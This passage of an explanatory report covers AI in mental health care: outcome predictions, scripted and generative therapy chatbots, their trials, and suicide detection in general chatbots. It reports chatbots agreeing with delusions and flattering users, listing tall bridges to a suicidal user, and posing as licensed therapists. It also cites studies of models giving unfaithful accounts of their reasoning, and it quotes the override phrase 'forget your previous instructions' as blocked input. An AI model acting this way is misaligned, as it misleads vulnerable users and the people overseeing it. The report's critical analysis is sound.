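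Supporters also feared that colleagues would do less for patients who were predicted to improve. This would repeat the mistake in the pneumonia case. The model learned from patients who received the usual support, so a prediction of improvement may not hold for a patient whose supporter does less. The interface can't prevent this, and the team again looked to training, supervision and continued monitoring.

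SilverCloud's *Exploring Machine Learning Tools to Improve Mental Health* describes further changes prompted by a pilot with six American supporters. The company changed "Likely to improve" to "Likely to achieve reliable improvement", and added a reminder of the latest score and an on-screen explanation of why a prediction is missing. All six supporters wanted to keep the tool and highly trusted its accuracy, though that trust is reassuring only if the predictions are accurate.

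### How a more detailed display won clinicians' trust

A Danish team made nearly the opposite choice about detail. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants to a national online clinic. Each psychologist used invented patients to try a prototype that predicts which of four treatments an applicant needs. The treatments are for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias such as a fear of heights.

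The prototype's model first combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score, much as a clinician adds up points, and then feeds these scores and some personal details into a form of logistic regression. To estimate uncertainty, the software runs the model 100 times with a random 5% of its units switched off. The screen plots the 100 results for each treatment as a rounded shape. The shape's position shows the probability, and its width shows how much the results varied.

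Kelly and colleagues found that three features helped the psychologists trust the model:

- the plots, which they read correctly even when they confused the words "confidence" and "uncertainty"
- lists of the factors for and against each treatment, which resembled their own reasoning
- explanations in terms of familiar questionnaire scores

The explanations also helped several psychologists notice a statement they had overlooked, in which an invented patient said he had a phobia. He was afraid of bridges and heights, but his questionnaire totals were all low. This result is more encouraging than that of the antidepressant experiment, but the study didn't measure whether the same display would help clinicians notice a wrong prediction.

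Much of the psychologists' trust in the model came from agreeing with it. One trusted it more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that they might both be wrong. The model learned from the clinic's own treatment choices, so it may share the psychologists' blind spots.

Evaluation data matter even when clinicians can follow a model's reasoning. The researchers had tested the model on patients left out of its training data, and it averaged 79% accuracy across the four treatments, but they didn't show the psychologists any performance figures. "I don't know how reliable or valid the model is," one said. The psychologists trusted it provisionally and expected proper studies before relying on it fully.

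They also said the model could send clear cases straight to an interview, provided that something checked for suicide risk, but should never turn anyone away. As at SilverCloud, they most wanted to avoid denying help to someone who needed it. Interviewing unsuitable applicants can also do harm. One psychologist described applicants who open up for an hour and are then rejected because of something they had already written on the form. The prototype couldn't read such free text, and all five considered this a serious gap.

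SilverCloud's supporters said they had no time for explanations. The Danish psychologists were also short of time, but one said they would look at the plots first and click further only if the case was unclear. The primary care clinicians in the antidepressant co-design study wanted something similar. A short answer with reasons available on request might therefore suit SilverCloud too, at least for surprising predictions.

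### Whether SilverCloud's predictions changed outcomes

SilverCloud has since tested its tool in a randomised trial at the Berkshire service. *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned supporters to work with or without the predictions, and the analysis covered 51 supporters and 1,034 patients. Over eight weeks, depression and anxiety scores fell at about the same rate in both groups. The trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit.

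Patients whose supporters saw predictions used the platform somewhat more. They completed about 14 more activities than the other group, which averaged 137, and visited 11 more pages, but they didn't spend significantly more time on it.

The only evidence of clinical benefit was weak. About 63% of patients received a poor first prediction on at least one questionnaire, and they were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the depression questionnaire if their supporter could see that prediction. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine outcomes, and neither the anxiety results nor the average depression scores showed the same benefit. The extra page visits came mainly from patients with good predictions, who visited 25 more pages, compared with three more for those with poor ones. This counts against the most obvious explanation for the benefit, which is that patients with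 poor predictions received extra attention from their supporters.

The trial's results are somewhat reassuring about the fears that shaped the design. In a survey after 12 weeks, supporters tended to disagree that they would scale back help for patients with good predictions, or that a poor prediction left them with nothing to do. They were neutral on average about whether poor predictions were demotivating. These are self-reports, and supporters may be reluctant to admit neglecting some patients. About 90% of the supporters were experienced, so the trial provides little evidence about novices, the group the designers worried about most. Most of the investigators worked for SilverCloud's parent company, Amwell, and owned shares in it.

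The rules about when to display a prediction also left out many of the trial's patients. Supporters had 2,391 patients in their care, and the analysis included fewer than half of them after excluding those who didn't qualify for a prediction. Many of the others had presumably left before their third questionnaire, and some of them may have needed help most. Hisler and colleagues suggest using a separate model to look for early signs of dropout.

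Patients had no say over the predictions. The investigators told supporters not to share them, in case they influenced treatment, and did not ask individual patients for consent because the study counted as service evaluation. Telling a depressed person that a model predicts she won't improve does call for care. But a patient who doesn't know about a prediction can't correct it, for example by explaining that her scores rose because of an exam.

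It is unclear why the predictions made so little difference. Hisler and colleagues suspect that short written messages give supporters too little opportunity to act on the predictions. They cite an earlier English trial in which supporters and therapists mostly spoke to their patients. That trial used much simpler predictions, based on how severe symptoms were at the start, and they brought small improvements for patients who were not progressing as expected. If Hisler and colleagues are right, phoning patients might help more than improving the model.

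Another possibility is that the tool gave supporters little new information. It relied on scores already on the screen, and supporters generally said that it confirmed their own assessments. The designers had protected supporters' judgement partly by leaving out anything that might replace it, such as a likely obstacle or a suggested next step. The trial compared the tool only with no tool, so it can't show whether leaving these out prevented harm or removed most of the benefit. Testing that would require a trial comparing the present version with one that also gives reasons or suggestions.

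## Scripted and generative therapy chatbots: Woebot, Tessa and Therabot

A therapy chatbot's replies go straight to the patient, usually with no professional present, whereas SilverCloud's predictions went to supporters, who could ignore them. The chatbot's designers therefore have to build most of their control into how it produces replies. Clinicians can check every line of a scripted chatbot before release, but it can handle only situations its writers expected. A generative chatbot can respond to almost anything a user types, but nobody can check its replies in advance.

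The best-known early therapy chatbots were scripted, but many new ones are generative. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes hybrids such as Wysa, which began as a rule-based chatbot and now runs generative AI inside a fixed framework.

### How each kind of chatbot handles a message

Woebot, which an American company launched in 2017, is a scripted chatbot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes its original design as a decision tree. Users mostly pick from suggested answers, but at certain points they can type freely. If a user types, "I shouted at my kids again. I'm a terrible mother," language-processing software uses her words to choose the next branch.

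A later version of the software sorted the user's problem into a category, asked her to confirm it, and then sent her to an exercise. In this case it would be "Thought Challenger", in which she writes down the negative thought, looks for the distortion in it (she has judged herself as a mother on one bad evening) and comes up with a fairer thought. Woebot Health told users that its writers composed the conversations. But if the software picks the wrong category, she gets a well-written reply to a different problem.

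The company also built an experimental generative version using OpenAI's models. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describe the layers between the user and the model:

1. A classifier looks for signs that the user may harm herself or someone else. If it finds any, the message never reaches the language model, and the user can open a list of helplines.
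2. A second classifier checks that the message is on topic. It turns away gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions".
3. The software puts the message into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt also contains fixed instructions, such as not to diagnose, give medical advice or repeat offensive language.
4. Microsoft, which hosts the model, filters both the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm content.
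5. The software checks the reply's format, compares it with a list of banned words and sends it to the user.

The user might then read a reply that mentions her children and the shouting, which no script could have contained. Nobody has read the reply before she sees it, and the filters and instructions block only the kinds of failure that someone anticipated.

Both versions of Woebot relied on the same classifier to detect a crisis, so the scripted version was not fully predictable either. The people who labelled the classifier's training data used a narrow definition of a concerning message, in which the user "expresses clear intent" to do harm or mentions having done so recently. CrisisTalk quotes a sample conversation with Therabot, a generative chatbot, in which a user mentions "thoughts of not wanting to be here". This set off Therabot's emergency module, which shows a button for contacting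 emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The user expressed no clear intent, so Woebot's classifier might have treated the message as ordinary sadness, and the script would have continued with an exercise.

### What Woebot's trials found

Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran the first trial of Woebot with 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. For two weeks, half used Woebot and half had a government e-book about depression at college. Afterwards, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and the e-book group averaged 13.7, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

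The trial provides modest evidence. The students knew which group they were in, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Woebot also sent a personal message every day or two, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the conversations from that of regular reminders. Alison Darcy, one of the three investigators, founded the company behind Woebot.

The trial by Campellone and colleagues is more useful for the design choice, because it randomised 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version of the same product. It took place in October 2023 and lasted two weeks. Campellone and colleagues give these averages:

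| | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the chatbot summarised correctly, according to the user | 69% | 98% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Messages exchanged | 342 | 267 |

The scripted version misread nearly a third of the problems that users described, while the generative version misread almost none. Users of the two versions were about equally satisfied and felt equally close to the chatbot. The misreadings may have done little harm because the chatbot asked users to confirm its summary before going on. The trial was too small to compare the groups reliably and did not measure depression or anxiety, so it does not show whether better understanding leads to better outcomes.

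After the trial, company staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The company reports this as a 100% success rate, but the test could miss unsuitable replies. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This broke none of the rules, but a clinician would be unlikely to approve it for someone who might have a drinking problem.

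The true violation rate could also be above zero even though none appeared in 2,207 replies. If each reply independently has a probability r of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 2,207 replies, this chance is still 5% when r is about 0.14%, or roughly one violation in every 740 replies. The trial also excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year.

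### Why Woebot closed

The generative version never went on general release. Woebot Health (2024) said 1.5 million people had used its app, but the company retired it on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company had wanted to add generative features, but the FDA had not explained how developers should test products that use language models. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) also cites competition from generative chatbots whose makers did not seek authorisation.

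If that account is right, the safer-looking design did not give Woebot a commercial advantage. Its clinicians could check every line, but the company closed its app partly because rivals offered more flexible conversation without going through the same process. Joe Braidwood closed one small rival, the generative therapy chatbot Yara AI, in late 2025 over safety concerns. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes his view that AI becomes "dangerous", not just inadequate, when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out.

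Woebot's scripts were easier to check than a language model, but outsiders could not check all of the system. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda et al., 2026) found that the company said it tested how accurately Woebot detected concerning language but published no figures, so even someone who had read the whole script would not have known how many suicidal users the chatbot missed.

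### How a scripted chatbot came to give dieting advice

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford wrote its content, and it ran on software from the company Cass, formerly X2AI. In a trial the researchers published in 2022, 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used Tessa or joined a waiting list. Those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those who waited.

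When the researchers read users' conversations, they found replies that praised people for the wrong thing. One woman wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and the chatbot encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. The script was written for users who would list their good points, and it had no branch for someone who couldn't name any. A scripted chatbot can therefore give a harmful reply even when people have approved every sentence, because a sentence approved for one situation can be used in another.

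Tessa became famous for a different kind of failure, when it gave weight-loss advice to Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was about to close its telephone helpline and keep Tessa running. Maxwell tried the chatbot and published its advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

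The researchers had not written this advice. Kate Wells reported for NPR in June 2023 that Cass had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature the year before. The head of Cass said NEDA's contract allowed the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed.

The advice was ordinary. A doctor might give it to a patient with high blood pressure, and it contained nothing that a general filter for harmful content is designed to block. It was dangerous because the people likely to read it had eating disorders. A rule against discussing calories would have been easy to add, but somebody had to see the need for it, and the people who knew these patients best apparently had no part in the change.

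The evidence for Tessa also no longer applied by 2023, because the 2022 trial had tested a scripted chatbot and the software had since changed. NEDA could still switch the chatbot off, and did, but it could no longer approve what the chatbot told people.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is generative. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire began work on it in 2019, and their first attempts went badly. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes a version that answered a depressed user with "Mm hmm, go on" and usually traced the problem to a parent by about the fifth question. The team then decided to write its own training data, and more than 100 people spent three years composing imaginary situations and good replies. The model learned from these examples but did not copy them, so the experts who wrote them influenced its replies but did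 not approve them.

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, with daily reminders for four weeks and optional use for four more. The others waited. The trial's report in *NEJM AI* gives the average change in symptom scores after eight weeks:

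| Group | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.7 |
| Generalised anxiety | −3.2 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Risk of an eating disorder | −10.2 | −3.7 | 6.5 |

The three groups used different scales, so the rows can't be compared with each other. The advantage over waiting ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a mental health treatment.

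Publicity for the trial has mostly quoted another figure, an average 51% fall in depressive symptoms. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats it. This figure covers only people who used Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, as people who join a study when they feel bad often do. Their improvement was more than half as large, so less than half of the 51% is a benefit over waiting.

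Nicholas Jacobson, the senior investigator, told Medscape Medical News (*Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human*, 2025) that the effects resembled those of the best human therapy over a longer period. The trial did not include any human therapy, so his comparison relies on separate studies with different patients. Participants did rate their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

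### How often staff stepped in

A person monitored every interaction with Therabot, according to the Associated Press' *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. Therabot sent its replies without prior approval, and staff contacted the participant directly if a reply was inappropriate. This is close to the third degree of control described in the first section, where software acts and a person watches. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

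Whether 13 is a lot depends on the unit. About 100 people used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each:

- 100 users × 260 messages = 26,000 messages
- 13 / 26,000 = 0.05%, or one correction per 2,000 messages
- 13 / 100 = 13%, or about one correction for every eight users

At the same rate, a chatbot with as many users as Woebot had would produce nearly 200,000 replies that needed correction. A small test could also miss the problem. If one reply in 2,000 were faulty, a sample of 2,207 would contain no faults about a third of the time, so the generative Woebot's clean result doesn't show that its filters worked better than Therabot's training.

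Therabot's monitors found 13 inappropriate replies, but they may have missed others. The physicians described in the first section, who checked AI drafts of messages to patients, missed two thirds of the faulty ones. If the monitors missed the same share, the actual number was about 39. They may well have done better, since watching for such replies was their task.

### What the trial shows about Therabot without monitoring

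The trial tested a chatbot together with clinicians who monitored it. The monitoring probably had little effect on the average benefit, because 28 interventions among 100 people can't account for most of the improvement. However, knowing that a research team was reading may have reassured some participants or encouraged them to keep going.

Staff supervision matters a great deal in judging Therabot's safety. The trial reports contain no sign of serious harm, but staff had acted in every case they noticed. Without them, a suicidal participant would have had only the on-screen button and whatever Therabot wrote next, and nobody would have corrected the bad medical advice a participant received. Some of these people would have been fine anyway, but the trial can't show how many. Finding out would require a trial that left suicidal people unmonitored.

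The investigators agree that the results don't justify releasing Therabot without human supervision. Michael Heinz, the first author, told Digital Health Insights that no generative AI "is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

If clinicians have to read every message, chatbots also save them much less time. The main argument for chatbots is the shortage of providers. Jacobson says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Of the studies reviewed in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), Therabot's had the most thorough monitoring, and most of the others reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

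Having clinicians read only what software flags takes less of their time. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a pilot study, 8% of participants set off at least one alert, and a clinician who reviewed the alerts found that none required a phone call. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) describes a student therapy chatbot that therapists could watch, with alerts for harmful replies, and no alert went off. The workload in both was small, but the pilot study had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Reviewers who see only the alerts also can't tell what the software missed, and REACH VET's clinicians have the same problem with veterans outside the top 0.1%. Alerts triggered by users' messages would also miss most of Therabot's 13 errors, because those were in the chatbot's replies.

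### Whether a purpose-built chatbot does better than ChatGPT

Therabot's developers spent three years on training data, but a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether that work made the chatbot more effective. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative comparison, in which 147 adults were assigned to one of three groups. One group used ChatMind, a generative app that leads users through structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, in which the user works towards a small practical step. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third had no chatbot.

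After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. On a second depression questionnaire, neither was significantly better than no chatbot. More participants completed all nine conversations with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

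The trial was a pilot, too small to rule out a useful difference between the chatbots, and it recruited people who were not in psychiatric treatment. Still, the ChatGPT group only had to chat three times a week for at least 10 minutes. If that is better than doing nothing, Therabot's advantage over a waiting list is weak evidence that its special training helps. That advantage was larger than ChatGPT's, but Therabot's participants were more unwell and so had more room to improve. Testing the value of the training would require a trial of Therabot against a general chatbot with the same reminders and monitoring. Heinz and colleagues also call for a comparison group that receives more than a place on a waiting list.

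The case for a purpose-built chatbot may depend more on preventing rare failures than on average benefit. A trial with 44 users of one app and 60 of another would be unlikely to detect a difference in how often such failures occur.

### Stigma, delusions and agreement

Researchers can look for rare failures by writing difficult messages themselves. Jared Moore and colleagues did this in a study for FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, several of Meta's Llama models and some commercial therapy chatbots.

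One experiment gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. As *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* summarises, the models expressed the most stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. In another experiment, the models answered messages from users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, mania or delusions. About one in five of the models' replies was inappropriate, whereas licensed therapists responded appropriately more than 90% of the time. Some chatbots listed bridges when a user mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York are tall.

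The models did worst on delusions. If a patient insisted that he was already dead, a therapist would gently bring the conversation back to reality without arguing or agreeing. Some models went along with the belief. Moore and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

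Sycophancy is a particular problem in therapy because cognitive behavioural therapy depends on questioning the patient's beliefs. The mother who shouted at her children needs a chatbot that responds with sympathy without agreeing that she is a terrible mother. Woebot's exercise would have prompted her to examine that thought regardless of what she typed. A generative chatbot might do this more sensitively, or it might deepen her self-criticism by agreeing with her.

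Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models in their test were no better than older ones. The evidence on later models is mixed. Over four months in 2025, researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, tested chatbots by posing as teenagers with mental health problems. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) lists the chatbots as ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still missed signs of other conditions. Darja Djordjevic, a psychiatrist who worked on the tests, named sycophancy as the chief risk in Marketplace's *Why teens shouldn't talk to AI chatbots about mental health* (2025).

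One would expect this pattern if developers fix the failures that attract attention. A message that mentions suicide is easy to recognise, and there is an agreed way to respond to it, but mania or an eating disorder may show only in a series of messages that each look harmless. The results can't be compared directly with those of Moore and colleagues, because the messages and scoring were different, and companies have since replaced all of these models.

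*AI Chatbots and Mental Health* (GAO-27-109184), a short briefing from the congressional auditor GAO dated 20 November 2026, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. It also reports that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies had advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but doesn't guarantee approval. Woebot Health also received this designation in 2021, for a postpartum depression product.

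According to GAO, companies can address sycophancy by changing the prompt instructions, the reward signals used in training and several other things, and users can adjust their own settings, but no single setting eliminates it. Relying on users seems unpromising in mental health care, since a person with a delusion is unlikely to look for a setting that makes the chatbot disagree. GAO also reports experts' warnings that some guardrails may not work and may not keep pace with the technology, and that it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care.

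### Whether a chatbot can explain its own replies

The operator of a scripted chatbot can explain any reply exactly by identifying the category the classifier chose for the message and the one reply the script gives for that category. The classifier's choice may be hard to explain, but every step after it is on record.

A user can ask a generative chatbot why it gave a piece of advice and get a fluent answer, perhaps with a reference to cognitive behavioural therapy, but that answer is not guaranteed to describe how the chatbot produced the advice. The same black-box model generates both the advice and this post-hoc explanation, composing them in much the same way from the conversation so far.

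The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026) notes that some chatbots have falsely presented themselves to users as licensed nurses or therapists.

Experiments have found models giving false or incomplete accounts of their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In these cases, the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time.

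In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The network hadn't used this method, though the description is a good explanation of how to add and the training data contain many like it.

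Exam questions and sums are very different from therapy, and later models may behave differently, so the percentages don't carry over. But the hint experiment does resemble sycophancy. A user who makes it clear that she wants to leave her husband gives the chatbot a strong hint. If it then advises her to leave and she asks why, it may cite boundaries and self-respect without mentioning that her own wishes swayed the advice. She would think she had received an independent opinion. A therapist can also give a false account of why she said something, but a chatbot with the same habit could mislead far more people.

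For each generated reply, an operator can still record the model version, the prompt instructions, which filters the message passed and whether a person has reviewed the conversation. These records don't explain why the model produced the reply, but they would let an investigator find out who changed the system and when. NEDA apparently did not know this about Tessa until a user published the dieting advice.

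## Detecting suicidal users of general chatbots and deciding when a person steps in

Many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot use a general one such as ChatGPT rather than a therapy product such as Woebot or Therabot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the percentage has stayed the same, the number is now at least 1.5 million.

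The 0.15% figure is uncertain because it comes from software that makes mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged 0.15% of users who had no suicidal thoughts, it would produce the same figure even if nobody was suicidal. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, and that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot. It doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15% for false positives.

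### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and, as ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reports, helped him draft a suicide note. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his chat messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be right, since a chatbot can repeatedly urge a user to seek help without anyone reviewing the conversations.

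Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, and that OpenAI has misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Florida had filed its own suit in June, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

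OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The states have yet to prove their claims in court, and the incidents they describe may all have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

### From detection to an emergency call

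A chatbot company can respond to a suicidal user in several steps, each more intrusive than the last, starting with detection. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Single messages can mislead such a model. For example, a question about a medicine looks ordinary unless the user said last week that she wanted to die.

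In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. It gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 60% to 83% or from 10% to 14%.

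The second step is to change how the chatbot replies. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond with sympathy and refuse to give instructions for self-harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 the company also began to move some conversations that showed acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it says follow safety guidelines more consistently. A month later, OpenAI reported that its newest model gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The standard for an acceptable reply is open to dispute, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

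Replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day Raine's parents sued, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. The company later reported over 95% reliability in a new set of long test conversations.

The third step is to show the user a helpline. ChatGPT refers Americans to 988, the national crisis line, and Britons to Samaritans. Claude shows a banner with local services, and Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and maintained this response when they pushed back.

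Only at the fourth step does another person find out. For adults, OpenAI launched an optional feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026, which works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation herself.
3. Trained reviewers read the exchange. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour.
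4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up in a worrying way, with no transcript.

OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that reviewers will read the conversation for this purpose only after the user has received the warning in step 2. Parents who link their account to a teenager's get similar alerts by default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers check concerns about self-harm or eating disorders before an alert goes out. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent will be told.

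The last step is to call the emergency services. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about teenagers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called doing so "very reasonable" if a teenager was serious about suicide and the parents could not be reached. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police about imminent threats to other people, but for users who may harm themselves it describes only directing them to emergency help. The help pages on parental controls and trusted contacts likewise leave any emergency call to the family or friend.

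The table compares what the two companies describe. Claude.ai is for adults only.

| Step | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated, and can draw on earlier conversations | Automated, and also picks up fiction about suicide and questions about helping someone else |
| Changed reply | Trained responses, and a different model for some conversations | Trained responses |
| Helplines | Yes | Yes, plus a digital safety plan |
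| Human review | Before an alert about self-harm goes to a parent or trusted contact | Internal procedures for concerns that users or outsiders report |
| Alert to someone the user knows | A linked parent or a chosen contact | None described |
| Emergency services | Users told to contact them; police notified of threats to others | Users told to contact them |

A company needs a different risk threshold for each step it might take. Anthropic accepts that its banner will appear for novelists and worried friends, which does little harm because they can ignore it. A message to someone's mother is harder to undo, and a visit from the police is harder still. The risk at which acting becomes worthwhile, p in the net-benefit formula for REACH VET, should therefore be very low for a banner and much higher for a call to the police.

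### What a threshold means for reviewers and users

Suppose a company screens one million users in a week, and 0.15% of them (1,500 people) express suicidal planning or intent. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

- true cases flagged: 1,500 × 90% = 1,350
- false alarms: 998,500 × 1% = 9,985
- positive predictive value (PPV): 1,350 / 11,335 = 12%

The table compares this detector with two others. In the calculations, each review takes 10 minutes, reviewers work 40 hours a week and escalate 80% of true cases and 10% of false alarms, and every user has a contact to alert. These assumptions are only illustrative, because OpenAI publishes none of these figures.

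| Sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 99% | 90% / 99.9% | 50% / 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 750 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 | 100 |
| PPV before review | 12% | 57% | 88% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 47 | 10 | 4 |
| Contacts alerted by mistake, with no review | 9,985 | 999 | 100 |
| Contacts alerted by mistake, after review | about 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Suicidal users with no alert, after review | 420 | 420 | 900 |

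The second detector is clearly better than the first, but it requires better software. Raising the first detector's threshold would give results more like the third column, with few mistaken alerts and many missed cases. Human review has a similar drawback. In this example, it prevents nine in ten of the mistaken alerts, but the reviewers also dismiss 270 of the 1,350 true cases that the first two detectors found.

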